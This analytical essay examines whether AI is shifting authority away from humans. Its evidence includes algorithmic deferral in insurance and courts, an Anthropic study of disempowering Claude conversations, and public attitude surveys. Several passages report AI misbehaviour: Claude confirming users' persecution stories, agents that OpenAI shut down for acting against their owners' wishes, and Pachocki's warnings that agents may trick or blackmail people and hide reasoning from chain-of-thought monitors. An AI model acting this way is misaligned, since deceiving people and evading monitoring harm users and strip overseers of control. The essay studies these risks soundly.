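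An employer can also discourage staff from overruling a program. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another American insurer, used a program to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a target for staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, which would have let staff overrule it only occasionally. UnitedHealth says that the program is only a guide and that doctors decide what to cover.

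Judges in Kentucky behaved quite differently. A 2011 law required them to consult a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The economist Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how they set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, and that the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. These judges answered to voters, whereas the Polish clerks answered to a supervisor. Whether approval becomes a formality seems to depend heavily on who can safely say no, and not only on how good the software is. (Ignoring the score wasn't necessarily better for defendants, some of whom stayed in jail when it would have favoured release.)

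EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides whether to lend.

A formal title can also make an AI system look more powerful than it is. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, but the decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so he kept the power. A study that relied on job titles to identify who makes decisions would be wrong about both Albania and the Polish job centres.

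### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines decisions that individuals make with a chatbot's help. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers treat a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

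Someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI system to write their comment on a building plan, and send it without noticing that it supports the developer. Their beliefs and values haven't changed, but their action no longer reflects them. By contrast, losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values. Someone who can't steer by the stars but has satellite navigation isn't disempowered under this definition.

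Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the team mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

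| What the grading model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions had actually been distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgements had actually been distorted | None found |

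Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 that showed it.

In the severe cases, some people asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others built up stories of being persecuted, and Claude confirmed them. Users had usually asked for Claude's judgement or wording themselves, and they seldom pushed back.

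Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than the average. Ratings fell below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them expressed regret. They stayed above average where people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those people didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The team also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

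To look for a trend, the researchers graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings about failed code, so troubled personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

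The grading is also less precise than the decimals suggest. The model came within one severity level of human graders more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human grade for every conversation except the severe ones.

The more important limit is that the researchers saw only single conversations. They couldn't follow a person from one chat to the next, see whether most people acted on the advice, or compare them with people who had asked a friend or a fortune-teller instead. They also studied only one company's consumer product, so the study offers no evidence about who runs institutions such as ministries or banks. The results are good evidence that a small minority hand Claude decisions they might later wish they had made themselves. For most users, this reliance ends when they close the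 chat, but it may not for those with severe dependence, one of whom asked whether to shower or eat first.

### Power for the owners

In most of these cases, power moved to other people. Cigna's doctors deferred to a system that the company had chosen and could change. Polish clerks lost discretion to a ministry, whose scheme ended after a court ruling. This favours the rival explanation, that authority is passing to the firms and states that run AI.

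Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, notes that frontier labs can use powerful models before anyone else and can afford to run them on a large scale. Each advance may then help them make the next one. If agents also let a company manage with 40 per cent fewer researchers, its leaders have fewer people to persuade. Humans still make the decisions, but fewer people take part. Moon and Boudreaux call this disenfranchisement.

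OpenAI's shutdown of the agents in July is the clearest test, because the agents had done something their owners didn't want and the owners were able to stop them. None of the other cases here involves an owner who tried and failed to take a decision back from a machine. The evidence up to late 2026 therefore fits the rival explanation better than the claim that AI itself has taken authority.

But owners have power over their systems only while they can tell what those systems are doing, and Anthropic already relies on other AI systems for most of that monitoring. The more work agents do, the more owners could come to resemble the Polish clerks, who had a formal right to object but little time or information to do so.

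### An insider's forecast

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development". He warns of extreme concentration of power, because work that once took thousands of experts will be within reach of "a few people operating a large computer". He also warns that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get their cooperation.

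Pachocki's most specific evidence concerns supervision. OpenAI has monitored its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. It avoided training them on how this reasoning looked, so that they would have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and training has to correct many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. An OpenAI manager who approves an agent's work after reading its chain of thought may therefore have seen less of its actual reasoning than it seems.

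Pachocki has an interest in presenting OpenAI's technology as momentous, but this admission doesn't flatter the company. It concerns a safety method that OpenAI had bet on, and he says no laboratory has solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The essay is less convincing on why OpenAI should continue. Pachocki's main argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. Kahn objects that this is circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Part of the defence also doesn't need new models, since Pachocki wants people to use the best existing models to secure critical computer systems.

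He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he denies that greatly speeding up such research is the right choice for researchers collectively. OpenAI's position resembles that of the two rival firms that each hand over decisions although both would prefer not to. It can be in this position without anyone there having to obey a machine. Its leaders can still pause a model, as they did in July, but they may feel unable to leave the race because of how other companies behave.

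Pachocki thinks the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved in improving the systems and keeping humanity in control of its own future. Control is a higher standard than involvement. An engineer who approves 200 changes a day and a board that can stop the process are both involved, but only the board has authority over where it leads. Pachocki's proposals are aimed at control. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety requirements before development continues. With that enforcement, a laboratory that held back would no longer lose its place to one that didn't.

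## Whether people's idea of the human is changing: surveys and experiments

The "ontological" part of the claim concerns changes in people's idea of what makes them human, which could happen even if people kept control of every laboratory and ministry. If Rees is right that the contrast between human and machine has stopped working, ordinary people should eventually find it harder to use.

If people's idea of the human were changing in the way the claim suggests, surveys and experiments could find them rating humans and AI systems as more and more alike in thinking, feeling and deserving respect. People would also care less whether a person or a program had written a poem, and more of them would be unsure when a question made them choose. If they still drew a firm line between themselves and machines, even in a new place, that would count against the claim.

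### Reading about AI, reading about trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the best-known experiments. They began discussing the subject at Stanford when AlphaGo was beating the top Go players, and they noticed that people talking about these victories often brought up what AI still couldn't do.

Santoro and Monin drew up a list of 20 human attributes (given in full in Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Two hundred people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for ten "shared" attributes, such as logic, language and memory, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as humour, morality and love. About 800 people then read an article, half of them about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read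 about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect".

They published the full series of five studies, with 5,111 participants, in 2023. The later studies tested whether the effect came simply from thinking of something nonhuman in human terms, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. In the last study, merely mentioning AI's progress produced the effect.

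A reliable effect can still be small. With 400 people in each group, an experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, the average reader of the AI article would score higher than only about 58 per cent of those who read about trees.

Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would play down the attributes they share with machines, but participants who read about AI considered logic and language as essential as before. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 56 per cent feared that AI would make people dependent on it for thinking, the second most common fear after job losses (64 per cent). This suggests that people still value thinking for themselves, since they are unlikely to worry about losing an ability they have stopped valuing.

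The experiments took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who routinely use these tools still feel threatened by them. Reading a brief article can also change people's answers for a few minutes without changing their beliefs in the longer term.

### Moving the line or losing it

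The AI effect looks much more like people redefining what it means to be human than giving up the belief that humans are special. When people heard news about AI, they put more weight on the traits they thought it lacked. Educated Europeans likewise found new grounds for human dignity after Copernicus.

A defender of the claim can read the same result as the rupture itself. If being human once meant being the creature that reasons, and people now define themselves by love and humour because machines reason too, then the old definition no longer sets humans apart. On this reading it doesn't matter that people still feel special, because they have had to change their idea of what makes them special.

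This is a fair reading of what a rupture might involve, but it fits the data poorly. Participants kept reasoning as part of their definition of the human, and the attributes they stressed still separated people from machines quite well. The reading also makes the claim very hard to refute, because if it counts as a rupture whether people keep the line between humans and machines or redraw it, only complete indifference to AI would be evidence against one.

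The defender could make the claim testable by predicting that people will run out of attributes they consider distinctively human. Researchers could put the original 20 questions to new raters every few years. If raters came to see personality, beliefs and humour, one after another, as shared with AI, and no new attributes replaced them, the category of distinctively human attributes would be failing. "Having a personality" already looks vulnerable, since chatbots now have manners that their users recognise. If people kept finding distinctive attributes, it would be more accurate to say that they are redefining the human.

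### When the machine seems to have feelings

*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people attribute a humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional abilities, and then judge real people to be less human and more like machines. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes some of the experiments. People who saw robots behaving emotionally, for instance by dancing, were more likely to support housing workers in capsule dormitories or replacing their meals with shakes. In another study, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating employees.

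When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, the effect reversed, and people saw other people as more human. This may explain how the AI effect can coexist with the dehumanisation results, since the contrast between people and machines would sharpen when a machine seems alien and blur when it seems to share people's feelings. If so, the AI effect could weaken as chatbots become warmer. That would be better evidence for the claim than anything in the tree experiment, though unpleasant, because people would be thinking less of each other rather than more of machines.

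Studies of how people judge art and writing suggest that they still distinguish firmly between humans and AI. In *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023), people valued art less if they thought AI had made it, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. *People consistently devalue creative writing* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar effect for stories and poems, which the researchers found very hard to remove. If the categories "human" and "AI" had lost their meaning, labelling work as AI-made shouldn't affect how people value it. Millet and colleagues interpret the effect as people defending a shaken worldview, but some readers may simply want to hear from a person, just as chess audiences prefer human players.

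### Minds, rights and blame

Researchers have also asked people more directly whether AI systems have minds. The longest relevant series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults, which the non-profit Sentience Institute began in 2021. In 2023, about one in five respondents said that some AI system was already sentient, meaning able to feel (Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli 2024). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17 per cent said so, 45 per cent said no and 38 per cent were unsure. With around a thousand respondents, the fall could be due to chance.

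Respondents also rated AI from 0 to 100 on being rational, thinking analytically, experiencing emotions and having feelings. The average of the four ratings rose from 45.5 in 2021 to about 48.5 in 2023, then was 45.6 in 2024. The 2024 figure is unweighted, so it isn't strictly comparable, but the averages don't suggest a steady rise. Support for legal rights for sentient AI barely changed, from 37 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2023. The clearest trend is in support for banning the development of sentient AI, which rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024.

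Even this trend depends on the wording. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The survey defined "subjective experience" as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. Only 31 per cent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 per cent disagreed. Among those who either agreed or disagreed, 43 per cent favoured a ban, far below the AIMS figure from later in 2024.

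The median member of the public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024, and the median researcher gave 1 per cent. The median estimates that AI systems would have it by 2100 were 60 per cent for the public and 70 per cent for researchers. The typical respondent in each group was therefore confident that current systems lacked subjective experience, but quite open to the possibility that later ones would have it.

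Dreksler and colleagues also found that most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers didn't think it was necessary for any of the abilities on the list. The public still largely held the older view that advanced intelligence comes with an inner life, while the researchers had separated the two, as Rees says everyone must. So the rupture Rees describes may have happened among specialists without reaching most other people.

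The findings on moral standing are less clear. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a study in which 975 people rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated ChatGPT as equal to a rock in its capacity for pleasure and pain, but considered a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Something seen as unfeeling but partly responsible for harm fits neither "person" nor "tool", and a supporter of the claim could reasonably call it a new kind of being. However, people have blamed companies for centuries without supposing that companies feel pain, so this combination is not unique to AI.

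People seem more willing to blame AI than to give it authority. Large majorities in both of Dreksler's groups thought that an AI system with subjective experience should be held responsible for its actions, but autonomy and civil rights such as voting were among the ideas they supported least. In experiments with 2,702 people, the Sentience Institute described an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral concern for it more than describing it as autonomous did, but autonomy had the larger effect on how threatening it seemed. People may therefore come to care about AI without becoming more willing to obey it.

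### What people expect by 2030

The gap between insiders and the public is much wider for forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic staff with American adults. Its authors include Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, whose economic models give very different paths for wages and growth. In August 2026, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff responded, according to a Korean account of the study, 박's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

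| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030 (workers only) | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (among adults who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

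The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found much larger differences in how fast people thought AI would improve and how much time it saved.

These answers are weak evidence that people have lost their central place, or even that they think they have. A forecast can be wrong, and someone who expects AI to win Nobel prizes may still believe that love and conscience make humans special. AI company staff know the technology well, but people who expect little from AI rarely apply to work there. The public's percentages leave out adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 per cent depending on the question. If they were included, the 39 per cent who expected a Nobel-level discovery would fall to between 31 and 34 per cent.

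Expectations can also move quickly. When the pollsters repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44 per cent. Both rounds came before the mathematical proofs of October and November, so the next figure may well be higher. A rise would show that people follow the news but would reveal little about how they define a human being.

### What people say and what they do

A questionnaire can miss a change that shows in people's behaviour, or find one that doesn't affect it. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2,370 people ranked their own attributes for an assessor. Those who thought the assessor was an AI system presented themselves as slightly more analytical than those who expected a human. In the tree experiment, by contrast, thinking about AI made people stress warmth and personality. These findings need not conflict, since a job applicant could believe that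 warmth is the essence of humanity and still hide it from the software that reads the application.

The correlation was only 0.06, so the type of assessor explained less than half a per cent of the variation. The effect also depended on what people believed about the machine. Those who first wrote down a reason why an algorithm might attend to emotion presented themselves as less analytical than people assessed by a human did.

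Games played for money give a somewhat firmer measure than survey answers. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played economic games with bots. A bot's apparent ability to feel affected how generous people were, while its apparent ability to think and act affected how much they trusted it. People can therefore treat a machine partly like a person in one respect and not in another, a difference that a single question about whether AI is "like us" would miss.

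Results also depend on who is surveyed. Many experiments recruit participants through the online research platform Prolific. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 64 per cent of the Prolific sample denied that sentient AI existed, compared with 45 per cent of the nationally representative sample. The two samples differed on 82 per cent of the questions, and Pauketat and colleagues could not explain most of the gap by age, income, politics or experience with AI.

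### One reading before ChatGPT

AIMS has only one wave from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show which way opinion was already moving. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) uses a better kind of sample, a probability-based panel, but the center had asked its core AI questions only twice, both times in 2026. Neither series could distinguish an abrupt change in Americans' idea of the human in 2023 from a drift that began in the 1990s.

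Most of this evidence is also American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers more than 30 countries and finds the most optimism about AI in Southeast Asia, but optimism about AI doesn't show whether people doubt human uniqueness. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covered 159 countries but surveyed only Claude users who chose to take part. One of them, an Israeli lawyer who feared losing the ability to read unaided, said that "thinking was the last frontier".

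Western samples are suitable for testing Rees's version of the claim, which is about a European idea, but much less suitable for testing a claim about all of humanity. If a survey in Japan or Nigeria found that respondents drew only a weak distinction between people and machines, the cause could be AI or a much older belief. Researchers would need an earlier survey from the same country to tell which.
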